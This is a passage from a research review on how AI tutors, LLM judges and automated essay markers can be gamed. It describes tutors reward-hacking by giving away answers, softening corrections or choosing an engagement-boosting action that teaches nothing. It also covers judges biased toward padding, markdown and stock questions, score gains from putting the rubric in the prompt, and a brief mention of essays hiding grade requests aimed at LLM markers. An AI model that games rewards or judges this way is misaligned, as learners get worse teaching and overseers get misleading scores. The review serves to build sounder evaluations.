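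*ClinTutor-R1* (2025), a project on tutoring groups of medical students, provides more direct evidence that the shortcut a tutor learns depends on what it is rewarded for. In early runs, a reward for reaching the correct diagnosis taught the tutor to reveal it too soon. Rewards for friendliness could make the tutor soften or skip corrections when a student proposed a dangerous inference. The team added safety rules that veto a dialogue's reward when broken, and vetoes fell from 8–12% of cases to below 2%. The team takes the drop as a sign that the tutor learned the rules, but the tutor could also have found ways to break them that the judge missed.

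Fixing one bad habit can encourage another. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports that models trained to imitate ordinary conversation wrote overlong replies, reaffirmed needlessly and asked superfluous questions. When the researchers added a reward based on length, other tricks appeared. All of the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that the researchers had found too expensive and slow to use in training.

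### Explanations that win by being long

*RLearner-LLM* (Bao, Denny and colleagues, 2026) studied written explanations for multiple-choice questions in biology, medicine and law. GPT-4o-mini judged explanations from two models, a wordy one trained on students' explanations and a more concise one with further training. It preferred the wordy model's explanations in 69 of 100 comparisons, although the concise model scored much higher on entailment, an automatic estimate of how strongly an explanation implies the correct answer. Training a model on such verdicts would teach it to write like the wordy one.

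Bao and colleagues attribute the result to verbosity bias, but they did not compare explanations of equal length, so the longer ones may have been better in some other way. Their final model also lost 95 to 5 to GPT-4o-mini, which they again attribute to verbosity bias. But GPT-4o-mini was judging its own writing, and it may have explained the material better.

Their remedy is to reward both entailment and a second model's rating of quality. In 11 of 15 combinations of model and subject, this raised entailment above its level before this training. But the program that measured the improvement also supplied part of the reward, and an explanation can raise its entailment score just by stating the answer. The researchers say that training on entailment alone produces snippets that repeat the answer. In the one case for which they give figures, it lowered entailment from 0.196 to 0.142.

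One version of their reward also penalises length, but hardly enough to matter. A 500-word explanation loses 0.01 on a scale that reaches 0.21. The other version has no length penalty.

### An action that pleases and teaches nothing

A developer can also reward engagement, measured by signals such as time spent or a student's apparent interest. Olukola and Rahimi simulated this with a program that teaches a course of 27 Python concepts. At each step, the program chooses one of eight teaching actions, such as explaining, giving a hint or setting an exercise. The action "encourage" raises the simulated learner's engagement more than any other but adds nothing to mastery.

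They trained four versions of the program. One was rewarded for engagement and another for mastery. The third had a mixed reward, weighted 30% for engagement, 50% for mastery and 20% for whether the action suited the learner. The fourth had the same mixed reward and two constraints. It could teach only concepts whose prerequisites the learner had mastered, and its actions had to maintain a minimum level of cognitive demand. Each version taught struggling, average and advanced learners in 30 sessions of 150 interactions, for a total of 120 sessions and 18,000 interactions.

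| Reward | "Encourage" chosen | Average demand (0–1) | Mastery gain, average learner | Severity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | 25.8% | 0.28 | 0.013 | 0.645 |
| Mixed | 32.6% | 0.31 | 0.012 | 0.317 |
| Mastery only | 1.9% | 0.39 | 0.018 | 0.105 |
| Mixed, with constraints | 12.2% | 0.43 | 0.017 | 0.102 |

The program still chose the useless action, "encourage", when mastery had half the weight in its reward. Olukola and Rahimi calculate that encouragement raises engagement by up to 0.8, which adds 0.24 to the reward at a weight of 0.3. But their program multiplies engagement by 3 before applying the weights, so the increase is up to 0.72. The mastery-only program received about 0.32 per interaction, so an average step of its teaching would add only 0.16 to the mixed reward. Because the two quantities are on different scales, their weights alone don't show how much each contributes.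 This difference in scale doesn't explain why the mixed program chose "encourage" even more often than the engagement-only one, and the researchers tested only one set of weights.

Their severity index combines high reward with broken safety rules:

index = (reward ÷ highest reward in any condition) × violations.

The violations term combines three rates: how often mastery rises too slowly, how often demand averages less than 0.4 over ten interactions, and how often accumulated engagement exceeds mastery by more than 20%. The program squares the rates, averages them and takes the square root. For the engagement-only version, the rates are 0.538, 0.708 and 0.677, which combine to 0.645. This version also earned the highest reward, so its reward is scaled to 1.000 and its index is also 0.645. The constrained version's rates are 0.214, 0.058 and 0.345, which combine to 0.237. Its reward was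 0.433 of the highest, so its index is 0.433 × 0.237, or about 0.102.

The ranking depends heavily on how the researchers built the test. They deliberately included the useless action and call it a worst case, since timely encouragement may help a struggling learner persist. The simulation therefore shows that a program will exploit such an action if one exists, but not how often real tutoring includes one.

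The index also counts low demand as a violation, and the constrained version had to respect a demand floor while it ran. If low demand were not counted, the index would be 0.093 for the mastery-only version and 0.124 for the constrained version, reversing their order. Even with low demand counted, the difference between them was not statistically significant. Olukola and Rahimi rescored the sessions with 20 combinations of window length and demand floor. The constrained version had the lowest index in 11 of them and the mastery-only version in 9. The engagement-only version was the worst in all 20.

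Another problem with the reward half of the index is that each version's total comes from its own reward function. The program multiplies mastery by 100 before counting it as reward. Multiplying by 200 instead would keep the mastery-only version's goal the same but double its index, even if it taught the same way.

The demand floor changed the program's behaviour. When the researchers removed it, the program sometimes repeated a single action for 85–93% of a session, and in one session it chose "encourage" 133 times out of 150. But because the floor applies to average demand, the program can easily meet it without teaching steadily. "Encourage" has a demand of 0 and "challenge" a demand of 1, so six encouragements and four challenges average exactly 0.4, which meets the floor. The floor may also depend on the prerequisite rule. Without that rule, demand fell below 0.4 in 60% of windows, although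 the floor was supposedly still in force.

Rewarding mastery alone nearly eliminated the useless action, with no constraints needed. This was possible because the simulator keeps an exact record of what each learner has mastered, which a tutor of real children doesn't have.

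## Do judges and benchmarks reward length, format and tutoring phrases?

Without a record of what each learner has mastered, developers mostly compare tutors by scoring their replies, usually with a reward model or an LLM judge. If the scorer rewards longer replies, bulleted layouts or questions of any kind, a tutor can rank higher without teaching better.

### What a high score certifies

*MathTutorBench*, which the TutorRL and EDUARDO teams both used as an outside check, scores teaching with a pedagogical reward model. Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025) trained this model to tell expert teachers' replies from novices' and report that it does so with high accuracy. They also found that models good at solving problems were not necessarily good at teaching. A high teaching score indicates that one reply looks more like an expert's than a novice's, but it doesn't measure what the tutor does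 in the rest of the conversation.

Results published by Macina and colleagues with EDUARDO show how far the two can diverge. The middle columns of the table below come from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which judged full conversations with a simulated student. The last column comes from MathTutorBench's reward model, which compared the tutor's next reply with a human teacher's at the same point in a MathDial conversation.

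| Tutor | Solution handed over | Teaching score, full conversation (1–5) | Beats teacher, single reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 1.92 | 60% |
| TutorRL-7B | 83% | 2.26 | 67% |
| Qwen3-14B | 98% | 1.24 | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5% | 4.75 (scored by itself) | 75% |
| EDUARDO-27B | 9% | 4.50 | 89% |

Qwen3-14B gave away the solution in nearly every conversation, yet its single replies beat the human teacher's almost as often as Gemini's did. Part of this contrast comes from the setting. The problems differ, the tutor joins the MathDial conversations halfway through, and about a quarter of Qwen3-14B's full conversations ran out of space, which lowered its teaching score. Even so, a school that saw only the last column would not know that this tutor gives solutions away.

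Other benchmarks use rubrics, which in TutorBench (2025) are written by experts. *Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classes TutorBench as mainly a test of single tutor responses. A high score on it means that the scorer judged a reply to meet the experts' criteria.

*MMTutorBench* (2025), a benchmark for mathematics tutoring with images, has a separate rubric for each problem that covers only the next step. An LLM judge scores six dimensions, including whether the reply is brief but sufficient and whether it stops short of the full solution. The rubrics make the judge's task more definite, but they also fix the right next step in advance, so a tutor that noticed a deeper misunderstanding and went back a step could lose marks.

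Some criteria barely distinguish one tutor from another. *CSTutorBench* (2026) tested 11 models on 17 questions about block-based programming for middle-school pupils. Every model scored at least 94% for age-appropriate vocabulary, so that criterion raised all the totals by nearly the same amount. But conciseness scores ranged from 0 to 100%, because many models wrote explanations long enough to overwhelm pupils of that age.

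TutorMoments tests whether a tutor's help suits the moment. Zhang and colleagues built it from recorded one-to-one sessions with American pupils in grades 2 to 7. Experienced mathematics teachers marked 1,536 moments at which the tutor should have either scaffolded or pushed for rigour (asked for harder thinking). An average of 3.5 teachers described each moment, and it is labelled with the kind of help that most of them thought it called for.

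The benchmark replays the transcript up to such a moment, then an AI tutor takes over for three messages. Claude Opus 4.6 plays the pupil and replies twice in between. It can read the whole original transcript, which makes it more likely to keep the real pupil's misconceptions. A language model then describes what the tutor did, and a classifier labels this as scaffolding, a push for rigour or over-scaffolding, meaning more help than the pupil needed. The benchmark also records which of 13 tutoring moves the tutor used.

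*TutorMoments* (2026), an announcement from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), stresses that the scores measure the tutor's behaviour, not learning. A high score means the tutor usually gave the kind of help most teachers thought the moment called for. The human tutors in the recordings scored 0.46 for scaffolding, 0.18 for rigour and 0.50 for avoiding over-scaffolding. These scores are not a fair measure of human tutoring, because the teachers were looking for moments that could have gone better.

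The scoring checks for scaffolding at the scaffolding moments and for rigour at the rigour moments. A tutor that gave a small hint and asked for an explanation in every replay could apparently do well on both without telling the two kinds of moment apart. Only the over-scaffolding score would count against it, and only if the hint gave too much help.

### Padding a reply and cutting it short

An evaluator can test a judge for verbosity bias by giving it two versions of a reply that differ in length but not in useful content. The short version might be the targeted question to the student who wrote 2/7, "Is 2/7 bigger or smaller than 2/6?" The padded version might greet the student, praise the effort and restate the problem before asking the same question. An unbiased judge should call this a tie, or prefer the short version if the instructions ask for brevity.

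The evaluator also needs a pair in which the shorter reply omits something important. For example, "You started with 1/3, which is the same as 2/6" leaves out the question. A judge that scores this version higher is rewarding brevity for its own sake.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, ran both tests on five LLM judges, using general questions and not tutoring. In 50 pairs, one reply was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better. The bias score is

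bias = share of verdicts for the longer reply − share for the shorter one,

so 0 means no preference and 1 means that the longer reply always wins. Soumik measured format bias in the same way, with pairs in which one reply used markdown (headings, bullets and bold type) and the other gave the same content in plain prose.

| Judge | Bias towards length | Bias towards markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
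| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Three judges favoured padding, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter reply. Claude's net difference was six verdicts out of 50, which could be chance, but Llama's was 22, which is too large to be chance. In another 25 pairs, Soumik cut a complete answer short, and all five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time, so Claude's lean towards shorter replies did not extend to incomplete ones. All of these judges date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently, so a team needs to run the test on the judge it uses.

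Reward models can also err in either direction. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer (171 words on average), a padded version of it (477 words) and an incorrect answer (184 words). The study measured how often each reward model ranked the correct answer above the incorrect one, first with the short version and then with the padded one. Padding doesn't change whether an answer is right, so the two rates should match.

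They did not match for any of the five. The oldest model could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones when their lengths were similar, but usually chose the right answer when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove a preference for length, erred in the other direction and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long right one.

For tutoring, overcorrecting a preference for length can be as harmful as the preference itself. A tutor trained on an overcorrected model could learn to cut short the worked example that a beginner needs, or to prefer a brief but wrong explanation to a careful one.

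Fein and colleagues reduced the reward model's length bias without retraining it. They averaged the model's internal activity over padded answers and over short ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents length. They then removed that direction from the activity before the model calculated its score. This narrowed the score gap between padded and short answers without making the model noticeably worse overall. The method didn't work for flattery, which doesn't seem to correspond to a single direction.

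Evaluators can also measure excess length without a judge. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) wrote 304 prompts that need only a very short reply, and the shortest adequate reply to each. They then counted how many extra characters 76 general assistants wrote. The typical excess varied about tenfold between models.

Some of the prompts are what a stuck pupil might type, such as "help" or "it doesn't work". The best response is to ask what the person needs, but many models gave unrequested material instead. If the shortest adequate reply is "What do you need help with?", at 27 characters, then a 427-character reply has 400 excess characters. Unlike a judge's opinion, this count has no bias to exploit, but it suits only prompts with an agreed minimal reply, which few teaching moments have.

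### When the judge chooses what the student reads

*Towards Reliable Generative AI-Driven Scaffolding* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied judges whose verdicts directly affect what students receive. A language model writes several messages to support a student's self-regulated learning, which means planning, monitoring and adjusting one's own study. Automated checks then select the message to send.

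Qian and colleagues tested two kinds of check. The first was whether a message addresses the study process it was meant to address, such as setting goals. A group of language models working together agreed almost perfectly with human experts on this, and did better than a single model or conventional machine learning. In the second, an LLM judge compares two messages and picks the more helpful one. They examined this judge for four biases: towards a position in the comparison, towards its own model's writing, towards length, and from making calls in sequence. They conclude that bias limits the judge's use.

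The near-perfect agreement applies only to the first check, whether a message is about goal-setting. That is close to a question of fact, and a longer message doesn't make it harder to answer. It is much harder to decide which of two messages would help a particular student more, so the judge can more easily rely on length or polish instead. A developer who quoted the agreement figure for the whole system would be claiming a level of accuracy that hasn't been shown for the helpfulness judge.

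General agreement figures have the same weakness. Qian and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4's verdicts matched people's preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But the remaining disagreements matter if they all favour the same kind of message. If a judge picks the longer message in every close case, students will keep getting longer messages, through the same selection effect as in the earlier calculation with 16 replies.

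### Layout, stock phrases and empty questions

Soumik's results for markdown were stronger than those for length. Four of the five judges strongly preferred the formatted version of the same content. Formatting can make text easier to read, so Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, compared with 73–97% for those four judges. With only 30 pairs, chance could explain the smallest of these gaps but not the largest.

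Headings and bullets suit a reference page better than a conversation. A tutor that replies to a student's answer of 2/7 with a bold title, three bulleted facts about denominators and a summary has written a handout instead of continuing the dialogue. A tutor trained on one of those four judges could learn to format its replies this way even if the judge had no preference for length.

Wording alone can also shift a score. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. Adding this phrase to the correct answer reduced the five reward models' accuracy in choosing it by an average of 22.6%. All five also preferred a wrong answer without the phrase to the same wrong answer with it. A tutor trained on such scores would learn to sound certain, even when it is wrong and the pupil can't tell.

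There is less evidence on typical tutoring phrases, and it is mostly indirect. In the scoring scheme that Neagu and colleagues drew from four benchmarks, a tutor loses credit if it answers and stops without a guiding question. Adding "What do you think comes next?" to any reply would literally satisfy that rule. The scheme also marks down generic content and stock help that ignores what the student has done, so a careful judge should still catch an empty question, but whether real judges are careful enough would need testing.

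Research on human tutors suggests that the distinction is worth testing. *Brief but Impactful* (2026) compared more and less effective tutoring dialogues, judged by how much they raised students' engagement in online learning. In the less effective ones, tutors gave "praise without action" and used phatic checks, which are questions asked as a formality, like the lecture's "Does that make sense?" In the more effective ones, tutors broke the work into concrete steps, checked understanding and used the answer to decide what to do next. Because both kinds of tutor praise students and ask questions, a scorer that counts praise and questions would rate them alike.

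Macina and colleagues designed EDUARDO's correctness gate to fail a conversation if the tutor uses heavy markdown or emojis, or repeats a phrase in three or more turns. These rules stop the crudest forms of format gaming, but they don't stop a tutor from asking an empty question in different words each time. The researchers deliberately left teaching style out of this gate.

A direct test would be cheap. For the student who wrote 2/7, an evaluator could ask the judge to score three replies of equal length:

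- a useful question in plain words: "Is 2/7 bigger or smaller than the 1/3 you started with?"
- the form without the substance: "Great thinking! What do you notice here? How could you check it?"
- the substance without the form: "2/7 is smaller than 1/3, so something went wrong when you added."

A judge that scores the second reply about as high as the first is rewarding tutoring phrases. The third reply helps show whether the judge gives credit for addressing the mistake or only for including a question mark. Repeating the test over a few hundred student mistakes would give a bias score that could be compared with Soumik's.

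### Putting the rubric in the prompt

In TutorMoments, Zhang and colleagues test every tutor with two prompts. The plain prompt only tells the model to use everything it knows about great tutoring. The "evaluation-aware" prompt explains the trade-off that the benchmark scores, and tells the tutor to scaffold when the content is challenging and push for rigour when the student has mastered the basics. All seven models that Ai2 tested scored higher with the evaluation-aware prompt.

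Macina and colleagues ran both prompts on 100 moments, with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the student and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. Each cell shows the score with the plain prompt, then with the rubric. The last column gives the approximate length of the tutor's messages in tokens.

| Tutor | Scaffolding | Rigour | Avoids over-help | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.60 → 0.90 | 0.31 → 0.60 | 0.52 → 0.81 | 43 → 46 |
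| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.94 → 0.92 | 0.31 → 0.83 | 0.75 → 0.94 | 60 → 54 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.40 → 0.79 | 0.71 → 0.91 | 44 → 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.83 → 0.98 | 0.48 → 0.92 | 0.67 → 0.97 | 84 → 88 |
| EDUARDO-27B | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.44 → 0.67 | 0.76 → 0.86 | 28 → 27 |

The scores are consistent with a sample of about 50 moments of each kind, so sampling error could shift a score near the middle of the scale by up to 14 points. Claude's 44-point rise in rigour and Qwen's 30-point rise in scaffolding are well beyond that. Gemini 3.5 Flash's small fall in scaffolding corresponds to a different result on one moment.

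One explanation is that the models can teach better than they do by default and only need to be asked. The tutor still has to work out from the conversation which kind of moment it is facing, because the prompt doesn't identify it. All five tutors also gave less unnecessary help, which is hard to fake by adding a phrase because it requires leaving something out. Message lengths hardly changed, so verbosity bias can't explain the higher scores.

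EDUARDO's results give this explanation some further support. EDUARDO was not trained on the rubric, but of the models given the plain prompt, its mix of the 13 moves was the closest to that of the rubric-prompted models. Macina and colleagues take this to mean that training for learning gains and following an expert rubric lead to much the same teaching. But EDUARDO's training also penalised handing over the solution, much as the rubric discourages over-helping, and this explains some of the resemblance.

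The other explanation is that the models write what the rubric rewards. Zhang and colleagues found that the models relied on a fairly narrow set of moves with the second prompt. According to Ai2, they often asked students to explain their answers, while human tutors used more varied strategies and were much more likely to let students work alone. The benchmark counts a request to explain a correct answer as a push for rigour, so a tutor can earn the mark by asking "How do you know?" even when the student has just explained or is ready for a harder problem.

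The simulated pupil probably won't show that a question is badly timed, because it too learns unnaturally easily. Zhang and colleagues noticed this even when the pupil had the original transcript to guide it. A real nine-year-old asked to justify a third answer in a row may only say "I just know".

Both explanations are probably partly right, but to different degrees for each score. The drop in over-helping is the best evidence of better teaching. The rise in rigour is the weakest, because one stock question could produce much of it, and Ai2 says its scorer detects rigour less reliably than scaffolding. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask teachers to read the replays, without knowing which prompt the tutor had, and judge whether each request for an explanation was worth making. They could also describe good tutoring in the prompt without using the benchmark's categories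 and see how much of the gain remains.

A TutorMoments score means little without the prompt used to get it. With the plain prompt, EDUARDO-27B beats Claude Opus 4.8 on scaffolding and over-help and trails it by 4 points on rigour. With the rubric added to the prompt, Claude leads on rigour by 25 points. A company could raise its product's ranking by adding a paragraph to the prompt for the test, so buyers should ask for results with the prompt that students will get.

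### Making a score harder to game

Length-controlled comparison tries to remove the effect of length after the judge has given its verdicts. Borisov and colleagues describe the version that Dubois and colleagues developed for general assistants. The evaluator fits a statistical model to the verdicts, with length as one of the terms, and then recalculates each win rate without that term. Suppose, with invented figures, that

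log-odds of winning = quality difference + 0.8 × length difference.

If two tutors are equally good but one gives answers that are one unit longer, that tutor has log-odds of 0.8 and wins 69% of comparisons. Removing the length term brings its win rate down to 50%. Borisov and colleagues report that this correction brought automated rankings closer to rankings based on people's votes.

Correcting for length can also remove credit for useful information. Borisov and colleagues cite an analysis by Hu and colleagues, which found that longer replies win mainly because they contain more information. If a tutor writes more because it explains why twelfths work, the correction takes away credit for that explanation too. Fein and colleagues add that such corrections usually remove the average effect of length over many prompts. They may not remove length bias when a judge chooses among several replies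 to the same student, which is when the bias determines what the student sees.

TutorRL and EDUARDO each used one judge in training and a judge from a different model family in evaluation. But judges from different families can share a bias. In Soumik's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3-70B had similar preferences for length (+0.40 and +0.44). Claude Sonnet 4 did not favor length, but it had most of Gemini's preference for markdown. A second judge is therefore useful only if someone has tested it for the bias in question.

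A judge should also not score tutors from its own model family if the ranking matters. In the EDUARDO comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its own conversations the highest teaching score of any tutor, 4.75 out of 5. It may have deserved that score, but we can't tell from the score alone. Fein and colleagues found a related bias in reward models, which score a text higher or lower depending on how closely it resembles particular models' writing. Removing a single direction, as they did for length, was not enough to correct this bias.

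Having people rate a sample of replies shows whether they share a judge's preferences. Soumik needed only 30 pairs and two people to show that people did not share most of the judges' preference for markdown. Human ratings also show how much error remains after correction. In Soumik's most successful method, the judge scores five criteria, reasons step by step and repeats the comparison with the replies in the opposite order. With this method, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched people's preferences in 71% of 400 comparisons, the best result of any combination tested.

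For tutoring, the raters need to be teachers, which costs more. TutorMoments employed 27 teachers at $35 to $45 an hour, and they annotated 122 of its 462 transcripts. Teachers also disagree with one another, so the benchmark uses the majority view.

The remaining approach is to write criteria that a response can't meet just by including a keyword. Chen and colleagues did this in TeachArena, a benchmark of 354 teaching tasks. In one task, two learners worked through the same six-step procedure with a tutor. Avery failed the two hardest steps while the tutor was withdrawing help. Blair got every step right but had heavy help throughout. A week later, Avery scored 5 out of 6 and Blair scored 3.

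The records show that Avery needed more support at the hard steps and that Blair never had a chance to practise alone, so Avery should get more help and Blair less, even though Blair has the lower score. To pass, a model must compare each learner's success with the help received, recommend opposite changes for the two, and explain why the later scores are misleading. A model gets no credit for using the word "scaffolding", or for making the right recommendation without evidence from the records.

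The scoring formula enforces this. For 100 of the 117 tasks that test judgement, the score is

0.55 × conclusion + 0.45 × explanation,

unless either part is zero, in which case the whole score is zero. A model that guesses the right conclusion and surrounds it with teaching vocabulary therefore gets 0, not 0.55.

High scores on judgement tasks don't guarantee good tutoring, however. The 17 models that Chen and colleagues tested averaged 0.89 on these tasks, but their rankings correlated only weakly (0.24) with their rankings in simulated tutoring conversations. GPT-5.5 scored 0.92 for judgement but ranked 16th of 17 in tutoring.

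In its tutoring conversations, TeachArena gives credit for ideas the learner works out and less credit when the tutor supplies them. One simulated learner believes that a treatment that does better in every group of patients must also do better overall. In this case, treatment A has the higher cure rate for both sizes of kidney stone but the lower rate when the groups are combined (78.0% against 82.6%). Claude Opus 4.6 had the learner combine the figures and explain the surprising result. GPT-5.5-Pro was correct and supportive, but its first reply explained that the groups were unequal in size and why that mattered, so the learner only had to agree. A judge scoring accuracy and warmth would have little reason to rate the two tutors differently.

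The reduction has only a small effect on the total score. If the learner shows mastery just after the tutor gives away the full answer, the tutor gets 20% of the credit, compared with 70% after a partial hint. The learner's progress makes up a quarter of the total score, and knowledge makes up half of that quarter, so the difference is 0.25 × 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.20), or about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Giving the answer away should also lower the scores for individual turns and for the conversation as a whole. Language models assign those scores too, so evaluators would have to test them with padded replies and empty questions, as they would any other judge.

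## Automated marking of students' work

Software also marks students' writing, and students can learn what earns marks from it. A student who notices that a marking program gives credit for long paragraphs and technical terms can supply both without understanding the subject any better. An AI tutor that coaches the student on drafts may encourage the same habits, especially if the tutor and the marking program run on the same model.

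### High marks for fluent nonsense

Essay-scoring programs are much older than today's language models. They measured features such as length, grammar and vocabulary, and combined them into a score that agreed well with human markers on ordinary essays. Les Perelman, a critic of these programs, built the BABEL generator to show what the features left out. BABEL turns three keywords into a meaningless essay full of rare words ("positively but exorbitantly altruistic" is a typical phrase). Perelman reports in *BABEL Generator* that the essays consistently earned high scores from every program tried. These included e-rater, which supplies one of the two scores for each essay in the Graduate Record Exam, an entrance test for American graduate schools. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020) reports that e-rater gave such essays 5 to 6 out of 6.

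Researchers at ETS, which makes e-rater, responded with a filter. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018) reported that the filter could flag BABEL's essays without adversely affecting a large set of honest ones, but added that BABEL was "just one type of gaming strategy". Perelman replied in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that the filter solved a problem that did not exist, because BABEL was a research tool meant to show that students could add the same features to any essay themselves. NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, describes a later test in which long words, extra paragraphs and greater length still raised e-rater's scores.

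Chatbots gave every student a way to generate fluent text. *AI-generated Essays* (2024) found that e-rater tended to score machine-written essays higher than human markers did. ETS explains that e-rater gives language features the same weight in these essays as in human-written ones, whereas human markers also assess reasoning and evidence. This is an example of extremal Goodhart because good language was a fair sign of good thinking in the essays used to build e-rater, but chatbots produce good language without the thinking.

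### How well language models agree with human markers

A language model can mark from a rubric with no training on scored essays. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, tried this with 22 models and essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 10, scored from 1 to 6. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

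Disagreements are weighted by the square of their size, so one two-point error counts as much as four one-point errors. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Testing organisations usually require 0.70, and human markers of these essays agree with one another at 0.745.

The best of 18 open-weight models reached 0.60 on 1,000 essays. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.75 on the first 50, matching human markers, but with so few essays the true figure could be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.85.

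Results for university work are more uneven. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, collected 761 psychology assignments from three British universities and had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark them. They used a fifth of the assignments to choose prompts. On the rest, the best method reached a kappa of 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan. In the study's breakdown, most of the gap in average error between Manchester Metropolitan and Cambridge comes from less accurate marking of work in the same grade band, for reasons the data don't identify. The mix of grades accounts for only 12% of that gap, although the University of Cambridge suggests that differences in the range of grades explain the variation in kappa.

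All three models gave marks too close to the middle of the range. On average, they gave nearly 12 marks too many to work that human markers scored below 50 out of 100, and nearly 12 too few to first-class work. When human marks differed by 10, machine marks differed by only about 3. Telling the models to correct for this did not make any of them more accurate. *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, a similar study of 50 bioscience essays, found that overall marks were broadly similar on average, but Cardiff University reports a gap of 40 marks on one essay. A school that checks only the class average would miss errors of that size.

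Adding a second model may help less than adding a second human marker. Corsi and colleagues found that all three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent.

Short answers are not necessarily easier to mark. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results from studies that used the same ten school questions. On its measure of agreement, GPT-type models scored 0.37 lower than encoders, an older design that uses the words on both sides of each word. Some of the questions that human markers found easiest were the hardest for the models. Many of the results come from models that are now several generations old.

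### Length, polish and stock phrases

In Rangel and Davalos's study, the models were less sensitive to essay length than human markers, the reverse of the verbosity bias that some judges of tutors show. Essay length had a correlation of 0.73 with human scores and 0.42 with the typical model's scores. The typical model scored the shortest fifth of essays half a point too high and the longest fifth 0.8 points too low. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) also found that models overrate short or undeveloped essays.

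Correcting for this can bring the old weakness back. Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-scored essays to fit a formula that combines the average score from three models with the essay's length. In one version it was

−6.91 + 0.57 × average model score + 1.39 × ln(number of words).

A formula combines three models' scores with the essay's length, and fixed cut-points turn the result into a score from 1 to 6. This raised kappa to 0.76, about the level of human markers. But it also lets students raise their scores by padding. If all three models give a 300-word essay a 3, the formula yields 2.73, which counts as a 3. If the student pads the essay to 600 words and the models still give it a 3, the formula yields 3.69, which counts as a 4. Longer essays were usually better in the sample, so adjusting for length improves accuracy as long as students don't know about it.

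Altering answers and scoring them again is a more direct way to look for such weaknesses. Walsh and Ivan (2026) did this in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* with 545 short answers to questions about handling workplace and study situations. In their scorer, GPT-5 models pick out relevant features, and a statistical formula fitted to human ratings converts these into a score from 1 to 5.

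| Change to the answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 |
| Sentence naming the skill the question tests | 3.09 |
| Scenario restated | 3.12 |
| Stock sentence promising a respectful, non-judgemental approach | 3.28 |

Repetition lowered the score, but Walsh and Ivan cite earlier research in which it raised another scorer's marks by 0.93 on a six-point scale. The stock sentence still raised scores and narrowed their spread, which suggests that weak answers gained most from it. Walsh and Ivan work for the company that built the scorer. They tried only one stock sentence, so a student who memorised several might gain more.

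Writing style can lower or raise the mark an AI gives. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote correct answers to 60 questions and then reworded each in three ways, keeping the content the same. They told two open models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, to ignore grammar and style. Informal wording still lowered essay scores by 1.9 points out of 10 with Llama and 1.2 with Qwen, and phrasing typical of non-native speakers lowered them by 1.35 and 0.9. Mathematics and programming answers lost little or nothing. A student could therefore gain marks on an essay by having a chatbot polish the wording. Neat layout may also help. TUM's *AI as Essay Grader* reports that GPT-4 tended to reward neat layout and polished language, while teachers focused more on the logic of the plot.

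Language models also have a weakness that e-rater did not. They follow instructions written in ordinary language, so a student could hide a request for a good grade in an essay. *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026) lists resistance to this as something developers still need to assess.

### When the coach and the marker share a model

Suppose an AI tutor suggests changes to a student's draft, the student makes them, and a similar model marks the result. The two models rate answers similarly, so the tutor's advice tends to raise the mark whether or not the student understands more. Repeating the cycle strengthens the effect, even though nobody is training either model.

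Take a question that asks pupils to add 1/3 and 1/4 and explain their method. The student first writes, "Add the tops and add the bottoms, so it's 2/7." The tutor advises setting out the steps and using mathematical terms. The student then writes, "First, I add the numerators: 1 + 1 = 2. Next, I add the denominators: 3 + 4 = 7. In conclusion, the answer is 2/7." A five-point rubric might score the two answers like this:

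| One point for | First answer | Revised answer |
|---|---|---|
| Showing a calculation | 1 | 1 |
| Setting out steps and a conclusion | 0 | 1 |
| Using "numerator" and "denominator" | 0 | 1 |
| Explaining why the parts must be the same size | 0 | 0 |
| Reaching 7/12 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 3 |

The student's mark has tripled, but the student will still say that 2/5 + 1/4 is 3/9. A more accurate marker wouldn't help, because this one applied the rubric correctly. The teacher could instead withhold the points for structure and terminology until the student has explained why the parts must be the same size before the fractions can be added.

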